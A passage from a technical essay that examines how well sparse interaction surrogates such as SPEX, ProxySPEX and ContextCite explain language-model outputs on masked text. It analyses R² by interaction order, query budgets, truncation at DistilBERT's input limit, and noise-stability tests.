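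A first-order surrogate does this well only if its coefficients are fitted to random masks. Kang and colleagues also built surrogates from Shapley values, and for reviews of 256 to 511 words these had an average R² of −6.77, far worse than always predicting the mean. They explain that Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the full text, not to predict outputs for other masks. Their negative R² is therefore not evidence that the first-order share is small.

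### What the first-order share reveals about all interactions

The best surrogate with terms up to order k has an R² equal to the variance captured by those orders, as the first section showed. A real fit falls short of this because it estimates the coefficients from a limited number of masks. For an ordinary regression with p coefficients and N random masks, the result is approximately

measured R² ≈ 1 − (1 − true share) · N/(N − p).

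In these experiments, a first-order fit to a 400-word text estimates 401 coefficients from 35,328 masks. The factor N/(N − p) is then 1.011, so a measured R² of 0.62 corresponds to a true share of about 0.624. For a 1,500-word review, the correction is about one and a half percentage points. Kang and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients slightly to reduce estimation error, so the underestimate should be no larger than this. The first-order column is therefore a good measurement of the first-order share for these texts.

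The variance contributions of all orders add up to the total, so this measurement also gives the combined share of all interactions. At 256 to 511 words, interactions account for about 38 percent of the variance for film reviews and about 56 percent for DROP. For HotpotQA with 64 to 127 sentences, they account for 47 percent. The value functions use the model's logits or probabilities for a fixed answer, so none of this variance is noise from random text generation. Interactions therefore matter on long inputs, at least when about half of the text is masked.

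How much of this interaction variance SPEX finds is harder to measure. The gap between the two columns gives only a minimum for what its interactions contribute, because the SPEX surrogate leaves out many first-order terms. For texts of 256 to 511 words, it has an average of 100 terms for film reviews and 57 for DROP, so most words have no term of their own, whereas the regression has a coefficient for every word. When SPEX still predicts better, its interactions must account for the gap and also make up for the missing first-order terms.

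| Task | n | Share of all interactions | Minimum share found by SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 38% | 14% |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 41% | 12% |
| DROP | 128–255 | 57% | 24% |
| DROP | 256–511 | 56% | 4% |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 52% | 7% |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 47% | 10% |

SPEX recovers practically all of the interaction variance for the shortest film reviews, but demonstrably recovers less than a third for the longest. It also lists fewer terms as the reviews get longer, averaging 370 for reviews of 8 to 15 words and 82 for those above 1,024 words. Because the shorter lists also leave more of the variance unexplained, they aren't evidence that the function is simpler.

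### Pairs and triples in shorter texts

On shorter inputs, researchers can fit every pair, and sometimes every triple, without searching for the important ones. Kang and colleagues did this with the Faith-Banzhaf index, which gives the best surrogate up to a chosen order when masks are drawn uniformly. The next table shows their R². A dash marks an order they did not fit because it would have taken too much computation.

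| Task | n | Order 1 | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 | Up to order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | – |

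These figures are also close to the true shares. A text of 63 units has 1,953 pairs, and the regression used 27,648 masks, so the figures could be too low by at most about three percentage points for HotpotQA and four for DROP. The figures for triples could be too low by somewhat more. With 31 units, the regression fits nearly 5,000 coefficients to 21,504 masks, and the measured 0.72 for HotpotQA could correspond to a true share of up to 0.78.

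DistilBERT's outputs on short reviews are clearly low-order, with single words and pairs capturing at least 90 percent of the variance in all three groups. Low-order terms capture less of the variance on the question-answering tasks. For HotpotQA prompts with 8 to 15 sentences, terms up to order four leave about 15 percent of the variance unexplained, even though these prompts have so few possible masks that the fit covers nearly all of them. For DROP prompts with 32 to 63 words, single words and pairs leave nearly half of the variance to higher-order terms.

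The comparison also shows that the R² of SPEX can be lower than low-order terms allow. For HotpotQA with 32 to 63 sentences, SPEX reached 0.57 and the regression on all pairs reached 0.59. With 16 to 31 sentences, SPEX reached 0.67 and the regression on all triples reached 0.72. This check is not available for longer texts, so the SPEX column is best read as a minimum for the variance that terms of order one to five capture.

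### Why pairs are hard to measure at 400 words

A 400-word text has 79,800 pairs of words, so a second-order surrogate has 80,201 coefficients, including the constant and the single-word terms. The 35,328 masks give fewer equations than unknowns, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. By the formula above, reducing the estimation error to a tenth of the unexplained variance would take about 880,000 queries for a single text. Including all triples would raise that to 117 million. Thies and colleagues describe regression methods for interactions in general as accurate but requiring an impractical number of queries.

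A pair's Fourier coefficient is no harder to estimate than a single word's. Each is a signed average of the outputs, and with N random masks its standard error is at most about 1/√N of the output's standard deviation. The difficulty comes from the number of pairs. With 35,328 masks, each estimated coefficient adds an error of up to about 1/35,328 of the output's variance to the surrogate. For 79,800 pairs, these errors could total up to 2.3 times the output's variance, so a surrogate that included every pair could have an R² below −1.

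A usable surrogate therefore has to drop most of the pairs, which is safe only if the dropped pairs together contribute little. Among 79,800 pairs with no effect, the largest estimate would typically be almost five standard errors from zero. A real pair can be distinguished from this noise only if it explains more than about 0.06 percent of the variance. Suppose pairs together account for 20 percent of the variance. If 300 equal pairs are responsible, each explains 0.07 percent, and a search can just barely detect them. If all 79,800 pairs contribute equally, each explains 0.00025 percent, and no method that looks for individual pairs can detect them with this budget. Fitting pairs at this length thus assumes that a small number of them account for most of the pairwise effect.

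It would nevertheless be possible to measure the total share of all pairs without knowing which pairs matter. Take two independent uniform masks S and S′. Let D be the number of units that they treat alike, either both keeping or both masking them, minus the number that they treat differently. Then the average of

f(S) · f(S′) · (D² − n)/2

over all such pairs of masks is exactly the sum of F(T)² over all sets T of two units. The reason is that (D² − n)/2 equals the sum, over all pairs of units, of the pair's parity term for S times its parity term for S′. In the invented example with "never" and "fails", the average over the sixteen ordered pairs of masks is 4, the square of the pair's coefficient.

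With 35,328 masks, there are 624 million pairs of masks to average over. If the mean output is first subtracted from f, the estimated share of variance from word pairs in a 400-word text would have a standard error between one and two percent of the output's variance, unless a few extreme outputs dominate the average. This is accurate enough to tell whether word pairs account for 10 or 30 percent of the variance. The same estimate for word triples would have a standard error of about 13 percent, which is too large to be useful.

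Kang and colleagues fitted their first-order surrogates to uniformly drawn masks, so they had suitable data, but they do not report this quantity. The separate shares of orders two and three at hundreds of words therefore remain unknown. The published results give the combined share of orders two and above, and a minimum for what SPEX could find.

### What happens with more queries

Butler and colleagues compared how R² changes with the number of queries for ProxySPEX, SPEX and a first-order LASSO. They used 20 film reviews and 50 DROP paragraphs, each 256 to 512 words long, 50 HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences, and 50 images with captions. For each input they tested four query budgets, from 2 to 8 times n log₂ n.

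The R² of the LASSO soon levels off as the budget grows, while that of ProxySPEX keeps rising up to the largest budget. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX has an average advantage of roughly 15 to 25 percent over first-order methods.

The levelling off is expected if the first-order share is already well measured. For a 400-word review with a true first-order share of 0.62, an ordinary first-order regression would lose about two percentage points of R² to estimation error at the smallest budget (6,915 masks) and about half a point at the largest (27,660 masks). Quadrupling the number of queries can thus raise its R² by less than 0.02, and no further queries can raise it above 0.62. The trees can also fit interactions, so this limit does not apply to them. They were still improving at the largest budget, so their final R² understates how much of the output they could predict with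 more queries.

SPEX does much worse in this comparison than in its own paper because it gets far fewer masks. It is competitive with the LASSO only at the larger budgets, and in a related test of which words to remove, it beat the LASSO only on film reviews. A HotpotQA prompt of 100 sentences gets at most 5,315 masks here, whereas Kang and colleagues used 31,488 for a prompt that size. With three sortings and 40 shifts, 5,315 masks are enough for only 32 bins per sorting instead of 256. The two papers are consistent, but the R² of SPEX clearly depends on the method and its budget as well as on the language model.

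The hierarchy measurements from the previous section also show that R² depends heavily on the number of masks. With enough masks, SPEX exceeded an R² of 0.9 on film reviews of 256 to 512 words. Kang and colleagues had obtained an average of 0.76 on reviews of almost the same length with about 35,000 masks. If SPEX kept its usual limit of five words per term in the longer runs, then terms of order one to five capture at least 90 percent of the variance for those reviews. Single words capture about 62 percent, so interactions among two to five words would contribute at least 28 percent. Butler and colleagues report no such run for a generative model, so it is unclear whether the 0.48 for DROP would also rise to 0.9 with enough masks.

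The ProxySPEX paper is also inconsistent about which generative model produced its results. The main text names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for DROP. The appendix names Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 8-bit precision for HotpotQA and the same model for DROP. The appendix wording is almost identical to that in the SPEX paper, so it may be left over from that paper, but the mistake could equally be in the main text. The curves may therefore extend the evidence to models with eight billion parameters, or they may cover the same three-billion-parameter model as before.

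### Sparse linear surrogates over sentences

Before SPEX, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reported that a sparse first-order surrogate can describe how a generative model uses a long context. The method identifies the sentences in a document that led the model to make a particular statement. It repeatedly deletes a random half of the sentences and records the probability of the statement. It then fits a LASSO with one coefficient per sentence to the logit of the probability, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.

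In one example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. The surrogate needed only 32 queries. Two sentences account for most of the variation in the outputs, which fall into four clusters depending on which of the two are present. On the logit scale, the effect of removing both is close to the sum of their separate effects, so they hardly interact. The LASSO can estimate 99 coefficients from 32 outputs, which ordinary regression cannot do, because nearly all of the coefficients are close to zero.

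To check whether this is typical, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 1,000 news articles to summarise and 1,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. They removed one sentence at a time and called it relevant to a statement if the statement's probability at least doubled or halved. The number of relevant sentences was often small even when the context was long. However, this test can miss redundant sentences. If two sentences both contain the answer, removing either one may change the probability very little, so neither would count as relevant.

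The main evaluation in *ContextCite* covers two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One dataset, TyDi QA, uses entire Wikipedia articles as context, with an average of 166 sentences and a maximum of 872. The evaluation therefore includes generative models on inputs with hundreds of units, and far more texts than the SPEX experiments. With 32 queries, the method matched or outperformed attribution scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and the removal of single sentences, and using up to 256 queries could improve it further.

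The results are difficult to compare with those for SPEX because Cohen-Wang and colleagues do not report R². They measure the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions, which depends only on whether the surrogate orders the deletions correctly. A surrogate can do this perfectly and still explain little of the variance. Suppose each of 20 sentences doubles the probability of a statement when present. The probability then depends only on how many sentences remain, so a first-order surrogate with equal coefficients ranks all deletions correctly. Its rank correlation is 1, but its R² for the probability is only 0.31. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also report the surrogate's typical error in absolute terms, but converting it into R² requires knowing how much the outputs vary.

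Both papers use HotpotQA. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe linear surrogates as often quite faithful and report high rank correlations on their benchmarks, including HotpotQA, where contexts average 42 sentences. Kang and colleagues found a first-order R² of 0.45 for HotpotQA prompts of 32 to 63 sentences. The experiments differ in that *ContextCite* uses larger Llama models, deletes sentences instead of replacing them with placeholders, and explains one statement at a time on the logit scale. But even without these differences, the results would be compatible, because a surrogate could rank deletions well while missing half of the variance. The *ContextCite* results are good evidence that a few sentences usually matter most, but much weaker evidence that their effects add up.

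### Which models the evidence covers

The R² results for texts with hundreds of units come from DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B. If the main text of the ProxySPEX paper is correct, some also come from two Llama models with eight billion parameters. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

Qin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used larger or newer models, but neither study reports R² for inputs of this length. Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, but the input was a 47-word puzzle and they did not report R². Cohen-Wang and colleagues included Llama-3-70B, but they measured prediction by rank correlation rather than R².

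*Focus-LIME* (2026) comes closest to this setting because it combines long texts with large models. It explains the outputs of GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 on CUAD, a collection of legal contracts. A smaller model first selects the parts of the text that seem relevant, and the method then masks only those parts when it queries the large model. The evaluation measures how far the output falls when the highest-ranked parts are removed. The standard method LIME, applied to the whole text, scored 0 on this measure for both models, while *Focus-LIME* scored about 0.5. An ordinary first-order method can therefore fail on a long document, but the result does not show whether it fails because the first-order share is small or because it uses too few queries. Masking only a preselected part of the text also again leaves the rest of the prompt in place.

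These studies do not show whether the share of variance that low-order terms capture rises or falls as models get larger. A more capable model might combine more facts from different places, which would add interactions, or it might cope better with missing words, which could remove some. At least the first-order share could be measured without SPEX or decision trees. For a 400-word prompt, about 7,000 random masks and an ordinary regression would measure it to within two or three percentage points, on any model whose probability for a given answer is available.

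## Where does reconstruction fail, and what could the missing variance be?

For DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words, SPEX explains an average of 48 percent of the variance in Llama's output, and a regression with one effect per word explains 44 percent. SPEX's R² and its lead over a first-order surrogate are the smallest that Kang and colleagues report. The unexplained 52 percent could come from a hundred interactions that a larger search would find, or from effects that no readable list of terms could capture.

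Part of the missing variance may come from single-word effects, because SPEX's short list leaves out most of those that the regression includes. Adding SPEX's interactions to the full first-order regression would show how large that part is and would need no new queries. The combined surrogate's R² would be roughly 0.44 plus the share of variance that the listed interactions explain. Kang and colleagues do not report such a fit.

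### What more queries would do

Four causes could account for the missing variance: too few queries, many small terms, high-order terms, and noise in the value function. They differ in how R² should change with a larger query budget.

With 256 bins, SPEX accepts a term only if the term accounts for at least about 1.7 percent of the unexplained variance, which is 0.87 percent of the total variance for these DROP paragraphs. Doubling the number of bins doubles the queries and halves this threshold. The table shows the R² that SPEX would reach on a 400-word paragraph in four idealised cases, in each of which a single cause accounts for all of the missing 52 percent of variance.

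| What the missing variance consists of | 35,328 queries | 70,656 queries | 1.13 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal terms of order five or below | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 equal terms of order five or below | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Terms of order six or above | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Real effects differ in size, so R² would climb gradually as queries are added instead of jumping. "Too few queries" and "many small terms" therefore differ only in degree, and the practical question is how many queries it takes to find the next useful term. If R² levels off, the likely causes are noise and high-order terms. SPEX's decoder cannot return high-order terms however many queries it uses, but boosted trees without a depth limit could still raise R² if smaller subsets of the same words also have effects.

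More masks would probably recover some of the missing variance on long inputs, since SPEX passed an R² of 0.9 on film reviews when it had more. Butler and colleagues report no such run for DROP, but their tree surrogates were still improving at the largest budget.

A simple mechanism could produce both small terms and high-order terms. Suppose the model gives its answer whenever a mask keeps more than half of the words, and otherwise doesn't. For a long text, single words then explain about 64 percent of the variance, triples 11 percent, sets of five words 5 percent, and larger sets the remaining fifth. In a 400-word text, the 11 percent is spread over 10.6 million triples, so no search could find them one by one. Yet the rule only counts the kept words and applies a cut-off. To check for such a rule, one can plot the model's outputs against the first-order surrogate's predictions. If the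 points follow a curve, applying that curve to the sum of the single-word effects would recover much of the variance that SPEX misses.

An AND of many words is a less likely source of the missing variance. On average, only one in 4,096 uniformly random masks keeps all twelve words of a given set. The AND of those words would therefore have to move the output by about 35 standard deviations to account for 30 percent of the variance.

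Noise could come from rounding, because Kang and colleagues ran Llama at 8-bit precision, which rounds numbers to 256 levels. Rounding the model's weights changes the model once, and the changed model may still respond smoothly to masks. If the software also rounds intermediate results, small errors can vary erratically from one mask to the next. Running the same mask twice would not reveal these errors, because they would usually be the same both times. Running a few hundred masks at both 8-bit and 16-bit precision would show how large the effect is, but Kang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

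Rounding probably does not explain the whole gap. On DROP paragraphs of 128 to 255 words, SPEX reached an R² of 0.67 with the same model at the same precision, so rounding noise can account for at most about a third of the variance there. To explain the gap at 256 to 511 words, the noise would have to be much larger relative to the signal, even though those texts are only twice as long.

### Why longer reviews yield fewer terms

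The number of terms SPEX finds on film reviews falls from 370 to 82 as the reviews get longer, which could suggest that the classifier's output depends on fewer interactions in longer texts. But the count also depends on what SPEX can detect.

The count is high for short reviews partly because SPEX can accept even tiny coefficients when few others share their bin. A review of eight words has only 256 Fourier coefficients, as many as SPEX has bins, so most coefficients share a bin with few others or none. The list for a short review may therefore contain many terms that hardly affect the output.

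For longer reviews, the additional queries only add more shifts, and the number of bins stays at 256. The unexplained variance also grows, so a term must be larger for SPEX to accept it. The next table shows estimates of this minimum size and of the largest number of terms that could pass, which is the explained variance divided by the minimum size.

| Task | n | Unexplained variance | Smallest acceptable term | Most terms that could pass | Terms found |
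|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 13% | 0.22% | 402 | 118 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 24% | 0.40% | 190 | 100 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 29% | 0.48% | 147 | 82 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 37% | 0.62% | 102 | 73 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 52% | 0.87% | 55 | 57 |

For DROP, SPEX finds about as many terms as could pass the threshold. The count can slightly exceed the estimated maximum, as it does here, because the estimate uses averages over paragraphs and some bins have less noise than others. The count of 57 therefore depends more on the threshold than on Llama, which could have hundreds more terms just below the threshold. For film reviews, the counts are well below the maximum because some terms are much larger than the minimum needed to pass.

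It would be fairer to compare reviews of different lengths by counting how many of the largest terms are needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 60 percent. Small terms would then no longer inflate the count for short reviews.

Kang and colleagues also report the number of terms as a share of all 2^n coefficients, which averages 3.78 × 10^(−302) for the longest reviews. Like the percentages in the first section, this share mostly reflects the size of 2^n. The shortest text in each group also dominates the average, because each additional word halves the share.

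The reported ratio does not match the stated lengths. With 82 terms and 1,024 words, it would be about 4.5 × 10^(−307), and smaller for longer reviews. The printed value fits a text of about 1,008 words, so either the group contains a slightly shorter review or the calculation has an error. Neither affects the question of sparsity.

### Reviews that exceed DistilBERT's input limit

The results for the longest film reviews have a more serious problem. DistilBERT can process at most 512 tokens, two of which mark the start and end of the text, leaving 510 for the review. Each word or masked-word placeholder takes up at least one token, so a review of 1,024 to 2,047 words cannot fit, no matter which words are masked.

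Kang and colleagues do not say how they handled such reviews. Their classifier, *distilbert-base-finetuned-sentiment* by lyrisha, is built on the standard DistilBERT model, according to its model card, which has no instructions for long texts. The usual solution is to cut off the end. An example in the documentation of SHAP, a software library for explaining model outputs, limits film reviews to 500 tokens when passing them to a DistilBERT classifier.

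If Kang and colleagues cut the reviews in this way, no word after the 510th could affect the output, so the effective number of units would be at most 510. This would exclude between half and three quarters of the words in the longest reviews, and some words in every review in the group of 512 to 1,023 words. The cut-off would also move by a few words from mask to mask, because a long word can take up several tokens when visible but only one when masked. This would create small interactions between words near the cut-off and earlier ones.

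The published figures are consistent with truncation, but also with a slow decline as reviews get longer. Between the two longest groups, the R² of SPEX changes only from 0.73 to 0.71, the first-order R² from 0.61 to 0.59, and the number of terms from 86 to 82. One additional query per review, with every word from the 511th onwards masked, would distinguish these explanations. If the output is identical to that for the full text, the model never received those words.

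Truncation would not undermine the claim that SPEX can search among more than a thousand units, because the algorithm would still have had to ignore the irrelevant ones. But the two longest groups would no longer be evidence about how a model combines more than about 500 words. Llama-3.2-3B accepts far longer inputs, so truncation does not affect DROP or HotpotQA. If the two longest groups were truncated, the DROP paragraphs of 512 to 1,023 words would be the longest inputs, counted in units, with meaningful R² results.

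### Too few masks for the number of words

Butler and colleagues used each surrogate to choose the words whose removal should change the output most, then removed them and measured the actual change. With 8n log₂ n masks per input, SPEX beat the first-order LASSO only on film reviews. They attribute the results on the other datasets to too few masks.

In nearly the same test with larger budgets, Kang and colleagues had found that SPEX did better than all first-order methods on long inputs from all three text datasets. For a HotpotQA prompt of 100 sentences, the smaller budget of 5,315 masks allows only 32 bins instead of 256. If a surrogate leaves 37 percent of the variance unexplained, a term must account for about 5 percent of the total variance for SPEX to detect it with 32 bins. A regression uses all 5,315 masks to estimate each coefficient, so its standard error corresponds to about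 0.02 percent of the variance. SPEX with 32 bins therefore misses many single-sentence effects that the LASSO finds easily.

Kang and colleagues nevertheless write that SPEX often outperforms linear and second-order models even with a sixteenth of its usual budget. They could fit second-order models only to inputs of up to 63 units, so this comparison must include short inputs and does not contradict SPEX's failures on longer ones.

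*Focus-LIME* describes a related failure of first-order methods, which it calls attribution dilution. With a fixed budget of masks, longer texts get fewer masks per word, and the estimated effects become more uncertain until they are indistinguishable from noise. In the main example, a 6,000-word contract, LIME would have to estimate 6,000 effects from 1,000 masks.

LIME scored zero on the legal contracts and on scientific papers, meaning that removing the 100 words it ranked highest did not lower the probability of the answer, to the precision reported. Removing 100 random words would be expected to have about the same effect. After a smaller model preselected the relevant passages, removing the top 100 words lowered GPT-4o's probability of the answer by 0.75 on the contracts and 0.41 on the papers. On film reviews averaging 228 words, narrowing the set of masked words improved the score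 by only 11 percent, so dilution seems to be much milder at that length.

Dilution does not mean that the model's output depends on thousands of words. When few units matter, a LASSO can succeed with far fewer masks than units, as in the *ContextCite* example, which used 32 queries for 98 sentences. A shortage of masks may not be the only problem on the contracts, because a *Focus-LIME* baseline that applied LIME to the smaller model with 10,000 masks also scored zero. The same smaller model was useful when the search started with paragraphs and then moved to sentences.

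Word-level masks may destroy the relevant passage. If the answer depends on an eight-word phrase, uniform word-level masks keep the whole phrase only once in 256 masks on average, while masks that hide entire paragraphs keep it half the time. The same dependence can therefore appear as a high-order interaction when words are masked and as a first-order effect when paragraphs are masked.

### Measuring the orders without finding any terms

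Researchers can estimate how much variance lies at high orders without recovering any terms, by comparing the outputs for pairs of similar masks. They draw the first mask, S, uniformly at random. To make the second, S′, they copy each unit's setting from S with probability ρ and otherwise choose it by a coin toss. Each unit then has a probability of (1 − ρ)/2 of being kept in one mask and hidden in the other. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), a paper about transformers and noisy data, uses such pairs to define noise.

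Let W_k be the sum of F(T)² over all sets T of k units, which is the variance at order k for k ≥ 1. Then

average of f(S) · f(S′) = Σ ρ^k W_k, summed over k from 0 to n.

This follows from multiplying the parity term of T for S by the same term for S′. Each unit of T contributes +1 if the two masks agree on it and −1 if they differ, which averages to ρ, so the product over all k units averages to ρ^k. Products of parity terms for different sets average to zero. The result is called the noise stability of f, and *Random Max-CSPs Inherit Algorithmic Hardness from Spin Glasses* (2022) defines it the same way for functions with real-valued outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, compares the effect to a low-pass filter because the factor ρ^k suppresses high orders most.

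The invented example with "never" and "fails" has W₀ = 0.25, W₁ = 0.25 and W₂ = 4. For ρ = 0.5, each word has a one-in-four chance of changing its setting.

| What changes | Probability | Average of f(S) · f(S′) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 9/16 | 4.5 |
| only "never" | 3/16 | −4 |
| only "fails" | 3/16 | −3.5 |
| both words | 1/16 | 4 |

The weighted average is 1.375, which matches 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 4. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.25, leaves 1.125. If we did not know the coefficients, we could combine this with the total variance and solve

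W₁ + W₂ = 4.25 and 0.5 W₁ + 0.25 W₂ = 1.125,

which gives W₁ = 0.25 and W₂ = 4. The test has found that nearly all of the variance belongs to the pair without estimating the pair's coefficient.

For a 400-word DROP paragraph with a first-order share of 44 percent, the curve would show how the other 56 percent of the variance is spread across higher orders. The entries below are correlations between the outputs for S and S′. At ρ = 0.99, S and S′ differ in two words on average. At 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, they differ in 20, 60 and 100 words.

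| Where the other 56 percent lies | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Sets of five words | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Sets of twenty words | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Erratic rounding errors | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With 5,000 pairs of masks, each correlation would have a standard error of at most about 1.4 percentage points, unless a few extreme outputs dominate. The same 5,000 starting masks would work for all four values of ρ, so the whole table would take 25,000 queries, fewer than SPEX uses for one such paragraph.

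A real paragraph would have a mixture of orders, and a few noisy correlations cannot determine every W_k. They do limit the total at high orders. If the correlation is 1 − δ, the share of variance at order K or above is at most

δ / (1 − ρ^K),

because each of those orders loses at least a fraction 1 − ρ^K of its variance. A correlation of 0.85 at ρ = 0.9, for example, would mean that sets of ten or more words hold at most 23 percent of the variance.

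The test cannot distinguish a few large terms from many small ones of the same order, so it must be combined with a search. Suppose pairs explain 30 percent of the variance according to the test, while the pairs on SPEX's list explain 5 percent. With a threshold of 0.87 percent per term, the remaining 25 percent would have to come from at least 29 pairs. Each further search that found nothing at a lower threshold would raise this minimum.

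A version that takes less compute changes a single word at a time. For each word, it averages the squared change in the output over all masks. The sum of these averages over all n words, divided by four, is Σ k W_k, the average sensitivity of f. Dividing this by the variance gives the average order of the terms, weighted by how much variance they explain. For "never" and "fails", it is 8.25/4.25, or 1.94, because almost all of the variance comes from the pair term.

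In the DROP example, this version of the test would need only a few hundred queries to tell whether the other 56 percent of the variance came from pairwise interactions or erratic rounding error. With pairwise interactions, changing one random word would typically move the output by about an eighth of its standard deviation, while with rounding error nearly every change would move it by about one standard deviation. None of the studies of SPEX or ProxySPEX reports either version of the test.

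### How sensitive transformers are

Theory gives some reason to expect that learned functions have little variance at very high orders. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, study transformers, the type of network behind all the language models discussed here, on strings of random bits. They prove that if a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, tiny changes to its weights greatly change its output on long inputs. Training rarely finds such fragile solutions.

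A transformer's attention averages over many positions, so one bit among n usually has a small effect. To make every bit decisive, the network has to amplify small differences, either with large weights or through layer normalisation, which rescales activations by their spread. Amplifying differences this much also magnifies the effect of any small change to the weights.

Hahn and Rofin confirmed the pattern on small networks. As inputs grew from 4 to 30 bits, solutions for parity, where every bit matters, became more fragile, while the fragility of solutions for majority vote hardly changed. They also trained networks on part of the table of a random ten-bit function. When the networks filled in the rest, the resulting function had lower average sensitivity than the true one.

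These results make it unlikely that a trained model's missing variance comes from learned interactions among hundreds of words, but they do not rule out interactions among six or twenty. The average sensitivity of a majority vote grows only with the square root of the number of input bits and is about 16 for 400 bits. The theorem gives no useful bound for such functions. Transformers learn majority votes easily, even though much of the variance of a majority vote is in terms that SPEX could never list. The theorem also covers only encoders, such as DistilBERT, in the limit of very long inputs, whereas Llama is a decoder, in which each position receives information only from earlier ones.

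Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, come closer to long prompts by studying four language models with inputs of 256 tokens. They estimate upper limits on the weight at order 15 or above. The limits based on noise stability are 0.0005 for GPT-2, 0.016 for Gemma and 0.02 for BERT and RoBERTa. Limits based on average sensitivity are looser, up to 0.19 for RoBERTa. The paper also reports that only five to ten tokens each have at least a tenth of the total influence on the output, so together these tokens have at least half of it.

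If the same limits held for masked DROP paragraphs, nearly all of the missing variance would lie below order 15, and high-order noise would be a minor factor. But the limits may not carry over, because Haris and colleagues add Gaussian noise to continuous inputs instead of masking words, so their orders count something slightly different. They also divide the weights by the average of f², which includes the squared mean. If the variance is only 5 percent of that average, a weight of 0.02 would be 40 percent of the variance.

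Another of their experiments suggests that low sensitivity is not guaranteed. They trained a transformer to predict the next token in Wikipedia text and measured its stability when random tokens replaced some of the originals. Without a penalty for instability, the model became less and less stable during training. Learning to predict text may therefore move variance towards higher orders, and the models behind the DROP results have had far more of that training.

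## Does a good fit on randomly masked text describe the model on the real text?

Kang and colleagues test their surrogates on text with about half of the words missing, but users give the model the complete prompt. A surrogate could therefore predict nearly every test output and still be wrong about how the model behaves on the prompt it is meant to explain.

### How far the masks are from the prompt

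A uniformly random mask over n words keeps n/2 of them on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. For a 400-word prompt, the average is 200 and the standard deviation is 10. Among 10,000 test masks, the one that keeps the most words would typically keep about 238. A mask that removes only ten words is 19 standard deviations from the average, so in practice it never appears.

The same R² on randomly masked text is much weaker evidence about the original text when the input has hundreds of units than when it has a dozen, because random masks are far less likely to include the complete text. With 12 units, one mask in 4,096 is the complete text, so a test set of 10,000 random masks would include it two or three times on average. With 400 units, the chance of drawing it is one in 2.6 × 10^120.

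### Interactions that half-masked text hides

Suppose an AND of k words adds c to the output when a mask keeps all k words, and otherwise adds nothing. A uniform mask keeps all of them with probability 2^(−k). The average of this term is c/2^k and the average of its square is c²/2^k, so its variance is

c²/2^k − c²/4^k = c²(2^k − 1)/4^k.

A single word with the same effect has a variance of c²/4. The formula gives 31c²/1,024 for an AND of five words, about 12 percent as much.

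The AND also looks simpler than it is. As the first section showed, its Fourier coefficients, one for every subset of its words, all have the same magnitude. Five words have 31 non-empty subsets, of which 15 contain one or two words, so orders one and two account for 48 percent of the variance. On the full text, all the Fourier terms have the same sign and add up to c. The last column of the table shows how much of c remains if a surrogate leaves out the terms above order two.

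| Words in the AND | Variance relative to a single word | Share of variance in orders one and two | Share of the effect that a second-order surrogate predicts on the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44% | 86% | 88% |
| 5 | 12% | 48% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |

R² can therefore be high, and the order can appear low, even when a conjunction has a large effect on the real text. For example, suppose 20 words in a prompt each add 1 to the output and an AND of ten other words adds 10. The best first-order surrogate has an R² of 0.98, but on the full text it predicts 20.1 when the true value is 30. Deleting one of the ten words lowers the output by 10, but the surrogate predicts a drop of 0.02. Only about ten of 10,000 test masks would keep all ten words and reveal the error.

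SPEX can represent an AND of five words exactly, but only if it finds all 32 coefficients. On DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words, a term must account for about 0.87 percent of the total variance to pass SPEX's threshold. A single word passes if its effect is at least 0.19 standard deviations of the output. An AND of five words with no other effects passes only if its effect, c, is at least about three standard deviations, or 16 times as large.

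### Masks that keep more of the text

Researchers can also fit and test surrogates on masks that keep each unit with a probability p other than one half. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) defines interaction scores for this case by weighting each set of players by the probability that it forms. For the AND of k words, the variance becomes c²p^k(1 − p^k). The best surrogate with one effect per word captures a share

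k p^(k−1)(1 − p)/(1 − p^k)

of it. The table applies both formulas to an AND of five words. The last column is for an OR of five words, where any one of them is enough to produce the whole effect.

| p | Words kept out of 400 | AND: variance relative to a single word | AND: first-order share | OR: variance relative to a single word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
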